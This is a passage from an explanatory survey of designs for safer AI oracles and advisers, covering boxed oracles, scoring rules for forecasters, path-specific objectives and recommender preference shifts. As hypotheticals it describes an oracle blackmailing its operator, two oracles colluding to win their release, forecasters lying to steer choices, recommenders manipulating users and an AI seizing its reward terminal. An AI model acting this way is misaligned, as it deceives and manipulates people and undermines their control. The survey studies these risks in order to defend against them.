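BoMAI could also try blackmail, threatening damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. The operator can also press the button and cut off the reward. This is a good answer to an open threat, but they also acknowledge that an operator might serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it. Such an operator wouldn't know which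 actions to avoid. Doing nothing at all would be safe, but then the operator couldn't use BoMAI's answer either.

### Two later versions

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves the same theorem with a more carefully defined penalty. A program can store information in its internal states as well as on its memory tape, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell. The new penalty therefore counts both. The paper also proposes two variants that aim for correct answers instead of just convincing ones.

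The first puts two AIs in the room to debate a yes-or-no question. One is rewarded if the operator decides on "yes", the other if the operator decides on "no", and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that an intelligent opponent will make false arguments harder to sustain. Outside a sealed room, either debater could win by seizing control of the procedure.

In the second variant, the operator ends each episode by stating the probability of some event. The AI's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. If the operator says 90%, the score is about −0.11 when the event happens and −2.30 when it doesn't. The AI therefore scores well by making the operator a better forecaster. It predicts which events will happen from a log of past ones, and it treats that log as unaffected by its actions, so it has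 no reason to make a forecast come true.

This improves on scoring an answer by how convincing it is, at least for questions that events will settle. An operator could still forecast those events well while holding false beliefs about everything else. The box also remains essential because without it, as Cohen and colleagues note, the AI would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

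### An oracle with a short list of answers

While BoMAI's safety comes from when its reward ends, the low-bandwidth oracle, the second design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, relies on how little it can say. The operators list answers that they think could not lead to the oracle's release, and it has to choose one. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

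People read the answer and act on it, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next. If the list contains companies and the question is which share will do best this week, the reward could be

R = (n − r) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's final rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The operators can also reward a choice by their own judgment. To find out which research project to fund, they could fund the oracle's choice along with a random one, and base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

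The reward has to cover one question at a time, which makes the oracle myopic in the same way as BoMAI. An oracle that maximized its total reward could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

Because people read the answers, self-confirming predictions are a problem again. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". Write ∅ for a blank answer and R(a) for the reward that answer a would earn. The condition is that the same answer a comes out best on both sides of

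argmax 𝔼(R(a) | ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(a)),

where the left side describes a world in which the oracle stayed silent and the right side one in which people read what it wrote.

Suppose three shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 3% if the oracle gave a blank answer. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, naming the second lifts it only to 4.5%, so the first is still the best answer. If naming a share adds three points, the second would rise by 7% if named and the third by 6%, and either would beat the first share's 5%. The oracle can then name any of the three and get the highest score, so it is choosing the winner instead of predicting it.

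### How much safety a short list buys

Armstrong and O'Rourke give no figure for the protection, but a simple calculation provides one. Let h₁ to hₙ be the chances that each of n permitted answers leads to harm. None of them is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, and the sum is n times their average:

worst ≤ n × average.

With 1,024 permitted answers, the worst answer is at most 1,024 times as likely to cause harm as the average one. If a random permitted answer would cause harm one time in a billion, a hostile oracle that always picked the worst one would cause harm at most about one time in a million. The quantilizer's guarantee has the same form, with 1/q in place of the number of answers.

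The bound covers only harm that comes through the answer, and it doubles with each bit added to the answer. If a random answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing harm, the bound is useless at 40 bits, which is five characters of ordinary text. A low-bandwidth oracle can pick a share to buy or a research project to fund, but it can't explain a cure for cancer.

### Two halves of a dangerous message

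An obvious way around the limit is to use several oracles. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 permitted answers, all of them safe. But the operators read the combined ten-bit message, and nobody has checked whether all 1,024 combinations are safe.

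If the operators can't score either half until they have both, the oracles can collude. Each sends half of a message that persuades the operators to release them, and both then collect far more reward than a correct answer would earn. Unlike Alice and Bob, who each discount any world where the other is on, each of these oracles expects the other's half to arrive.

The solution is for the operators to check the first oracle's half of the answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before they ask the second. This requires a question whose parts they can check separately. A two-dial safe's combination meets this requirement if each dial clicks at the right number, because they can test the first number before they ask for the second. If their only test is whether the safe opens, which takes both numbers, they can't reward the first oracle until the second has answered.

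## Forecasts for each option, with people choosing among them

An oracle could forecast what would follow from each option and let people choose. For a hospital deciding between two treatments, it would estimate the chance of recovery with each and recommend neither. An oracle that names one share to buy, by contrast, has more or less made the choice for its readers.

Asking for a forecast for each option also avoids many self-confirming predictions. A prediction affects the world mainly by changing what people do, and a forecast for one option already assumes that people choose it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this advantage and the new problem it brings. The forecasts influence which option people choose, and people only see how the chosen option turns out.

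### Lying about the option nobody tries

Suppose option A succeeds half the time and option B one time in ten. A person picks the option with the higher forecast. The forecaster's penalty is then its squared error, (y − p)², where p is its forecast for the chosen option and y is 1 if that option succeeds and 0 if it fails.

If the forecaster is honest, the person picks A. The forecast of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 whether or not A succeeds, so the penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports A at 5% and B at its true 10%, the person picks B, so nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false. The penalty is then 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 one time in ten, for an average of 0.09. The lie reduces the forecaster's average penalty by almost two thirds and lowers the person's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

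The forecaster could also get B chosen by exaggerating its chances, but people would then test that forecast, and reporting B at 60% leads to an average penalty of 0.34. Understating the better option's chances adds no penalty, because people don't choose that option and so never test its forecast.

An honest forecast of probability q has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero as the result becomes certain. The forecaster therefore prefers whichever option is easiest to predict. This would do no harm if A succeeded 95% of the time, because an honest forecast would have an expected penalty below 0.05 and the forecaster would have no reason to steer anyone towards B. The preference becomes a problem when the best option is uncertain. Hudson notes, as an extreme case, that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

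Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but it is guaranteed to reward honesty only if neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes this assumption from a 1956 paper. The assumption fails here because the person asking uses the forecast to decide which event takes place.

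The problem first came up in work on decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the results of each action, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such a market can reward traders for lying. They also proved that if people always take the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can make a single forecaster both reveal the best option and forecast it honestly. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which ones are good.

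Traders in a prediction market can also have a financial motive to misreport. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. Traders earn money by improving on the previous forecast. If this trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, where the trader has improved nothing and so earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

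### Trying every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reward honesty about every option only if people have some chance of choosing each one. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that nobody will ever try, both expect the same score from any given report, so the score can't lead each to state their own belief.

Their solution is for the decision maker to choose at random, using known probabilities, and to divide the score by the probability of the option that came up. If R(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and S is an ordinary proper score for the forecast about a, the forecaster receives

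S / R(a).

An option that is chosen one time in a hundred counts a hundred times as much when it is chosen, so on average every option counts equally. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. Students will prepare for every question if each has some chance of being graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

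In the example, suppose the person takes the option with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.34. If it reports 5% for A, the expected penalty for A rises to 0.25 + 0.45², or 0.4525, and the total to 0.5425. The lie now adds about 0.2 to the expected penalty, however rarely the person tries A.

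This honesty requires the person to sometimes take an option that they have just learned is bad. In the example, this only lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49.6%. But if one of the options is a lethal drug, no chance of taking it is acceptable, and a forecaster that predicts the person would never take it has no incentive to be honest about it. Making the chance tiny causes a different problem. If the person tries an option one time in a million, a learning system gets no feedback about it for a very long time and then gets a penalty multiplied by a million. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the division requires them.

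Borrowing from the counterfactual oracle would remove the need to divide. The person could arrange in advance to choose completely at random in 1% of cases and score the forecaster only in those. The forecaster couldn't influence which options came up in the scored cases, just as the oracle can't influence the erasure event. But the person would still have to accept the bad choices that come from choosing at random.

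Other researchers have tried to keep the honesty and avoid the bad choices:

- **Simultaneous reports.** In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), several people report at once without seeing one another's answers. None of them can be sure which choice the combined reports will lead to, and this uncertainty does the work of the random choice. A forecaster clever enough to predict the other reports would not have that uncertainty.
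- **Proxies.** *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for an option's consequences. For instance, the energy company could score forecasts of next year's sunshine and wind, which it can measure whatever it builds.
- **Scoring advice that nobody followed.** *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) judges a recommendation by the value it would have had, given facts that come to light later. Advice to carry an umbrella can earn its score from the weather, even if the person left the umbrella at home.

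The last two methods work when people can find out how an untried option would have turned out. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home can still see whether it rains, but the only real evidence about a new treatment comes from giving it to patients. *Beyond Self-Resolution* notes that its guarantee fails if people always follow the advice and observe only the result of the action they took.

### Paying for good results

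The person can pay for success instead of accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a percentage of the company's profit and asking the expert what to do. The expert then shares the company's interest in profit, and the company can follow the advice every time.

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments of this kind also reveal how good the expert thinks the recommended action is. They describe the payment as a sale of shares in the project. In a simple version, a share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price of each further fraction of a share rises steadily from zero. An expert who thinks that a whole share is worth m keeps buying until the price reaches m. By then the expert holds m shares and has paid m²/2 for them, so the score is

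m·y − m²/2.

With option A, the expert buys half a share for 0.125 and expects it to pay 0.25, so the expected gain is 0.125. With option B, the expected gain is 0.005. The expert does best by recommending A and stating its true chance of success.

This score differs from the one that rewarded lying in only one term. Half the squared-error penalty, counted as a negative score, is m·y − m²/2 − y²/2, and the difference is the final term, which contains the result but not the forecast. A counterfactual oracle can't affect that term, but a forecaster that influences people's choices can, and under squared error the term penalises success.

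Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, besides the recommendation, the person can reward an honest report of the action's expected value but not of other details, such as the chance of a particular side effect. Any reward for getting such details right would give the expert a reason to recommend actions with predictable details. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same one. Under a common accuracy score, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

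A person with two experts can divide the work between them. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert recommends an action and earns money if it turns out well, while another forecasts the action's outcome and earns money for accuracy. The forecaster has no reason to distort its forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect which action is recommended.

Paying an AI adviser by results, however, removes much of what made advice attractive. An AI that owns shares in a cure gains whenever people adopt it, so it has a reason to persuade them and to promote the cure through any back channel it can find. Hudson objects that the person would have to specify what they value, which is difficult, and that an outcome might change their values or their ability to report them honestly. The person could reduce the first problem by waiting and judging only the outcome that occurs, but this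 makes the second problem worse, because the AI then gains from anything that improves the person's verdict.

### Forecasts that still affect their own result

Forecasting each option separately prevents self-confirming predictions only if the options are described in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a professor choosing where to have lunch. If the options are just the names of restaurants, a forecast that the professor won't enjoy one of them may lead the professor to order something cheap there, and the dull meal then confirms the forecast.

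Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what a forecaster does when it has this kind of influence. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest.

In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

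f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the AI publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability of a run matches it. The average squared-error penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. If the AI instead announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 94.6% and the average penalty is only 0.054. The AI's best forecast is therefore an exaggeration that makes a run almost certain.

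Oesterheld and colleagues show that the error is limited if the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. Designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like when there are two possible outcomes, but no rule can do this when there are three or more. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in the simulations of a simple two-outcome setting.

Some training methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts because they adjust the forecast to fit the outcomes without rewarding its influence on them. Even then, 10% and 90% are both honest forecasts for the bank, and the AI's choice between them matters a great deal to depositors.

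### Two forecasters with opposed scores

Hudson's own proposal keeps a symmetric score and lets people always take the best option, but uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters, this is

S₁ = s₁ − s₂ and S₂ = s₂ − s₁,

where s₁ and s₂ are ordinary proper scores for the option that the person chose. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the person towards a predictable option no longer helps a forecaster, because it makes the other's task easier too.

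The person also has to believe the more favourable forecast when the forecasters disagree about an option. Here is the earlier example again, with both forecasters honest about B.

| Forecasts for A | Option chosen | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 5%, second says 50% | A | −0.2025 | 0.2025 |
| Both say 5% | B | 0 | 0 |

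If both forecasters lie about A, either can gain 0.2025 by switching to the truth, because the person then believes the higher forecast and picks A, which exposes the other's lie. Exaggeration also fails. If one forecaster puts B at 80%, the person picks B, and the other forecaster can gain 0.49 by reporting the true 10%.

Hudson's theorem shows that in every equilibrium, the person picks the best option and every forecast for that option is honest. An equilibrium here is a set of reports in which no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report. A companion theorem shows that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so such honest forecasts are unlikely to come about by accident.

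The method also helps with the professor's lunch. The person can split a long list of detailed options in two, ask which half contains the better choice, and repeat. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options. Hudson proves that the forecasters remain honest throughout, even though their early answers affect the later questions.

Forecasts for the rejected options are less reliable. In the example, both forecasters could put B at 30% instead of 10%, and neither would gain by correcting it. If people want accurate forecasts for these options, they have to occasionally pick one at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, they can limit the random choice to options they would be willing to take, which excludes the lethal drug.

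Believing the more favourable forecast is an uncomfortable rule for anyone worried about safety. If one forecaster gives a drug a 1% chance of killing the patient and the other gives it 40%, the doctor has to act on the 1%. In equilibrium the forecasters never disagree like this, because Hudson assumes that they all know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make different mistakes, and the rule favours options whose dangers one of them has missed. With two forecasters, most people could safely use the average instead. The only condition Hudson's proof for that version places on these people is a standard one about how they rank uncertain prospects, but the proof still assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

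Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated person with random preferences chose among the options, favouring those with better forecasts. The training rewarded forecasters for any influence they had on that choice.

Forecasters trained only for accuracy learned to steer the person's choice. They became the most accurate about whichever option the person chose, but their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the person's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all options and the person's results both kept improving. In another experiment, Hudson started with a forecaster that already steered. Zero-sum training with two differing forecasts from the same model removed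 the steering faster and more completely than training in which forecasts had no influence on the choice.

These results support the mechanism, but only in a very small world. The simulated person chose partly at random in the main experiments, so those experiments don't directly test the theorem's case of a person who always takes the best option.

### If the forecasters work together

The theorem assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed, so it doesn't cover collusion. In the table, two forecasters that both lie about A get the same scores as two honest ones. If both want B for some other reason, they can agree to lie without lowering their scores, as long as each trusts the other not to break the agreement for a gain of 0.2025.

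Hudson considers groups of forecasters that change their reports together, but only to raise their scores, and a group can't raise its total score when the scoring is zero-sum. The danger comes from motives outside the score, such as the hope of release that led the low-bandwidth oracles to collude. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers a single expert who cares which decision people make, and proposes compensating the expert when they make one the expert likes less. To set the right amount, people have to know what the expert wants, but with an AI, they are worried that its preferences are hidden.

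Two copies of the same model would be the easiest pair to build, and they would satisfy the assumption that both forecasters have the same information. But a copy that predicts the other will reason exactly as it does also predicts a score of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no incentive to report truthfully. Hudson's training avoids this by holding one forecast fixed while adjusting the other, although that doesn't guarantee that a more capable forecaster would treat the other's answer as fixed. Separately trained forecasters would find it harder to coordinate, but they would also have different information, a case the theorem does not cover.

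## Training an adviser as if its advice did not change the reader

A forecaster that steers people towards a predictable option is one case of a wider problem. If a system's score depends on what people do, the system can raise its score by changing the people. A news app that earns money from clicks can find articles its readers like, or it can make its readers easier to please. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to reward the app for finding those articles but not for changing its readers. Designers choose a quantity to protect, such as the readers' opinions, and score each action during training as if it had not affected that quantity. Effects that don't pass through the protected quantity still count as usual.

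Farquhar and colleagues call such a quantity "delicate" because it is hard to say what value it should have, and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. Political opinions are one example, since it may be unethical to specify which ones a system should encourage. A share price is another, since moving it on purpose may be illegal. Designers therefore try to leave the system with no reason to change the quantity, rather than rewarding a particular value.

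### Following the arrows from decision to reward

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in an AI's situation. A square stands for the AI's decision, a diamond for its reward and a circle for anything else. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to tell from the diagram which things an AI could gain from observing and which it could gain from controlling.

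In the news app's diagram, one arrow runs from the recommendation to the click, because readers can click only on what they see. Another runs from the recommendation to the readers' tastes, and a third from their tastes to the click. An AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Tastes lie on such a chain, but if the designers remove the arrow from the recommendation to tastes, the chain breaks and the AI has no incentive to control them.

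Farquhar and colleagues erase the arrow only in the model that calculates the score, so recommendations still change tastes in the real world. When the system makes many recommendations over time, they have to erase other arrows too. For example, a satisfied reader may spend more hours in the app, which may also change their tastes.

### Clicks from tastes that the article did not change

Let a be an action and ā a default action, such as recommending nothing. Let Z_a be the tastes that follow from a, and Z_ā the tastes that follow from the default. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest value of

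𝔼[U(a, Z_a)],

where U is the reward. A path-specific objective replaces this with

𝔼[U(a, Z_ā)],

apart from a constant that is the same for every action. The action still has its real effects on everything else, but the score uses the tastes that would have followed from the default. Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer, had proposed much the same calculation in 2016, mostly for single decisions. Farquhar and colleagues extend it to long sequences, in which protected and unprotected quantities keep affecting each other.

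Here is an invented example, in which readers' tastes would stay as they are without the app.

| Article | Clicks with present tastes | Clicks with the tastes it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 |
| Divisive | 5 | 9 |

Ordinary training compares 6 clicks for the plain article with 9 for the divisive one and picks the divisive one. The path-specific objective compares 6 with 5 and picks the plain one. Even if the system correctly predicts that divisive articles would eventually earn 9 clicks, the extra 4 don't count because they come from changed tastes. The operator therefore gets 3 fewer clicks than it would under ordinary training.

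A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, which in effect removes its incentive to influence anything people might do in response. A path-specific objective can be more selective about which incentives it removes. For example, the news app can still be rewarded for making readers loyal if its designers think a good service deserves loyalty.

### An ice cream and a simulated news feed

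Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective on a small puzzle in which an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into the river.

An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. By that scoring, pushing the person in doesn't open a short cut, so the agent goes the long way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short way, because the person was no longer on the path. Its average reward rose to 1.43, but fell to 0.9 once they subtracted 11 points for each push, a penalty hidden from the agent.

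They present this as sensible adaptation, since the agent is responding to a change it did not aim for. It is also a little chilling, because the agent has no more reason to reverse a harmful change in the person than it had to cause one.

Farquhar and colleagues' second test used a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal and came back more often. The recommenders were small neural networks. Every ten steps, the simulation replaced the worst with copies of the best, which favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. For the path-specific version, they used protected tastes in the score for choosing which networks to copy.

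Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended, and training took less than 15% longer. But tastes still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommender chose every article at random, because in this simulation any article makes its readers want more of the same.

### Planning in a world that is wrong on purpose

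Designers can also put the false assumption into the model that an AI plans with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an AI that learns a model of the real world, then plans with a version of that model altered in one respect that its designers specify. The AI finds the best action in the altered model and performs it in the real world.

Holtman's main example is an AI that makes paperclips and has a terminal where people can correct its reward function. The AI can make ten paperclips, or it can type in a new reward function that awards 10^10000 points. If it plans with an accurate model of the world, it chooses to type, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. If it plans with an altered model, in which the current reward function also scores everything that happens later, whatever anyone types, it expects to gain nothing by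 typing and makes paperclips.

This protects the terminal's signal but not the terminal itself, which the AI could still melt down for paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal closer to the factory.

The people in the altered world have a terminal that doesn't work, and in Holtman's earlier simulations they end up attacking the AI, which affects how the real AI behaves. An adviser that planned for readers whose opinions never respond to its advice could go wrong similarly, because it would be preparing for the behaviour of people who don't exist.

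Holtman also describes an oracle that plans for a world where people always see a blank screen. This is more convenient than a counterfactual oracle because the operators never have to hide a real answer. As a result, though, the oracle has no record of what people do when the screen is blank. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. That may be good enough for routine questions, but it is much less plausible when people urgently need an answer.

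### Measuring how far a recommender moves its users

Farquhar and colleagues remove an incentive to change users' tastes but don't check how much those tastes change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict the change before a recommender is deployed, then penalize it in training. They learn a model of users from records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose, and use it to simulate how the same users' tastes would develop under a new recommender.

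Their training adds up three scores. The first is how much users engage with the recommended items, given their tastes at the time. The second is how well the same items match the users' initial tastes. The third is how well they match the tastes users would have developed under a recommender that picks at random, which stands in for having no recommender. A recommender that moves people towards items they would not otherwise have liked gets lower second and third scores.

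In a simulation with known tastes, the results were as follows.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random picks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender trained only for engagement got the most engagement, but it did so by changing its simulated users' tastes. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The third recommender got about 30% less engagement. Its high total is weak evidence by itself, because it was trained to maximize that total, but its users' tastes also stayed closer to their original tastes and to those they would have developed with random recommendations.

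Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation, so these numbers don't show how often real recommenders manipulate anyone. The experiment does show a risk of relying on a learned model of users. When they trained the recommenders inside such a model, it estimated the engagement-only recommender's total at 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. For the recommender trained on all three scores, it estimated 15.15 against a true 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but its estimate was more than double the true total for the recommender that changed people most.

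### Changes that nobody rewarded

An AI system can change people's opinions even when it gains nothing by doing so. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes an incentive to control something, where the AI gains by influencing it, from an "impact incentive", which also covers influence that is a side effect of pursuing something else. Path-specific training removes the incentive to control the protected quantity, such as the reader's opinions, but the side effects can remain.

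If the divisive article in the invented example earned 7 clicks with readers' present tastes instead of 5, it would beat the plain article under the path-specific objective too, and readers' tastes would change just as much as under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising.

They therefore also require the protected quantity to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily if somebody presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political opinions might be stable in this sense, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions, but they also say that stability seems hard to prove, and their own news feed didn't have it. The point about many influences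 is weaker for an adviser that people consult about nearly everything, because much of the influence then comes from one source.

Protecting a quantity can even make a side effect worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned. A recommender that plans ahead and counts the loss of trust avoids clickbait. If the designers protect users' attitudes, every recommendation is scored as if the user still trusted the recommender, so the recommender has no incentive to stop showing clickbait. Holding trust fixed removes the incentive to exploit people's changing attitudes, but it also removes the incentive to keep their trust.

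### Drawing the right diagram

The objective covers only the routes that the designers include in their causal diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that a diagram that leaves out a real causal link can miss an incentive that the AI has. In the news app, the designers might protect each reader's tastes but forget that readers send articles to their friends. Divisive articles could then get clicks by changing the friends' tastes, and training would reward this just as ordinary training would.

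Experiments can't fully settle what the score should be, either. Farquhar and colleagues note that, over more than one step, no experiment can measure the effect along the permitted paths. Measuring it would require a reader who had responded to the earlier articles in every other way but whose tastes had developed as if those articles had never appeared. In a simulation, designers can calculate what such a reader would do. For real people, they need further assumptions and a way to observe opinions, which is difficult to do.

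Then there is the course that opinions would have taken without the advice. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate it:

- **A trusted policy.** Designers simulate how opinions would develop if a simple, trustworthy system took the AI's place. They consider this the most principled method, and it did slightly better than the others in the news feed.
- **A rule for the opinions themselves.** Designers assume a typical pattern of change, such as each user slowly becoming fonder of a favourite topic.
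- **No change.** Designers freeze opinions at their present value, which works if they can record them and expect them to move little.

The choice can decide what the AI recommends. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the plain article would earn only 4 clicks from readers whose tastes had already turned divisive. Let p be the chance that their tastes would turn anyway, because of friends or rival apps. The path-specific scores are then

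plain: 6 − 2p
divisive: 5 + 4p,

and the divisive article wins if p is more than 1/6. At 10% the plain article leads by 5.8 to 5.4, and at 20% the divisive one leads by 5.8 to 5.6. An operator that earns money from clicks would have an obvious interest in the higher estimate, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used random picks as a stand-in for a user who could take in everything available and choose freely, though they accept that a random feed only approximates this ideal. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, random picks also changed tastes.

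Even a correct natural course can lead to bad advice. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. An AI assistant could persuade him to become a poet, but he would then hate it. An objective that judges everything by his natural preferences, which still include the ambition, would reward the assistant for making him a poet and keeping him one, even though he would be miserable and would no longer have the preference that the designers meant to respect.

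### Telling informing from manipulating

People ask for advice because they expect it to affect what they decide. Suppose a patient asks an AI whether to have an operation, and the AI's reward is the patient's health a year later. Its message can affect that result only through what the patient comes to believe. If the designers protect the patient's beliefs, by scoring each message as if it left them unchanged, the path-specific score is the same for every message. The AI then gains nothing by lying, telling the truth or answering at all. If the designers leave beliefs unprotected, the AI is rewarded for any message that leads to the healthier choice, including one that frightens the patient with invented risks.

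The designers could add a separate reward for accuracy, which would stop the AI from inventing risks but not from choosing which true facts to mention, and in what order, for their effect on the patient. They want to let the AI's messages change the patient's beliefs through evidence, but not through fear or flattery. A single true sentence, such as "one patient in fifty dies", can work through both evidence and fear. To separate the two, somebody has to decide how much fear is a reasonable response to a 2% chance of death. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to protect is a complicated ethical decision, and their method starts after someone has made it. Measuring how strongly an AI's messages persuade people would not settle that decision.

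Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can avoid this decision. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates every exposure at −100, but after the first he believes the theories and rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as they come in, the total becomes positive at the third exposure, so the AI does better by showing him the theories, which most people would call manipulation.

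The same numbers also fit a different story. Bob is a smoker, and the AI keeps reminding him about his health. He resents the first reminder, but it persuades him to quit, and he is grateful for every later one. Many people would call that good advice. Since the mathematics is identical in both stories, whatever distinguishes them has to come from outside it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring an AI whose users' preferences can change. One uses the preferences people would have had without the AI, and they put the path-specific approach in this category. Each of the eight either allows some influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious, which they propose, permits a course of action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, this rule allows the AI only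 to do nothing, whichever story is true. A heavy impact penalty leads to the same result.

They don't conclude that designers should give up. They argue that influence is much of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, and that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This reply is fair where people broadly agree about what helping means, as they do about teaching someone to read. It is less useful when the influence is on political opinions, because people who disagree about politics also tend to disagree about which messages inform and which manipulate.

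## AI that proposes plans and people who approve them

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a far more intelligent AI could work the same way. He called this "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, who worked there, replied that most of the danger comes from the search for a good plan, which is much the same whether the AI carries out the plan or shows it to somebody.

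### Changing one instruction

Karnofsky describes an agent as a program that uses a set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, and then performs that action. A tool makes the same calculation but explains the result instead of acting on it. The user sees the highest-scoring action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions scored well. Programmers write the calculation and the action as separate steps in nearly all modern software, so he expected that they could usually replace the second with an explanation.

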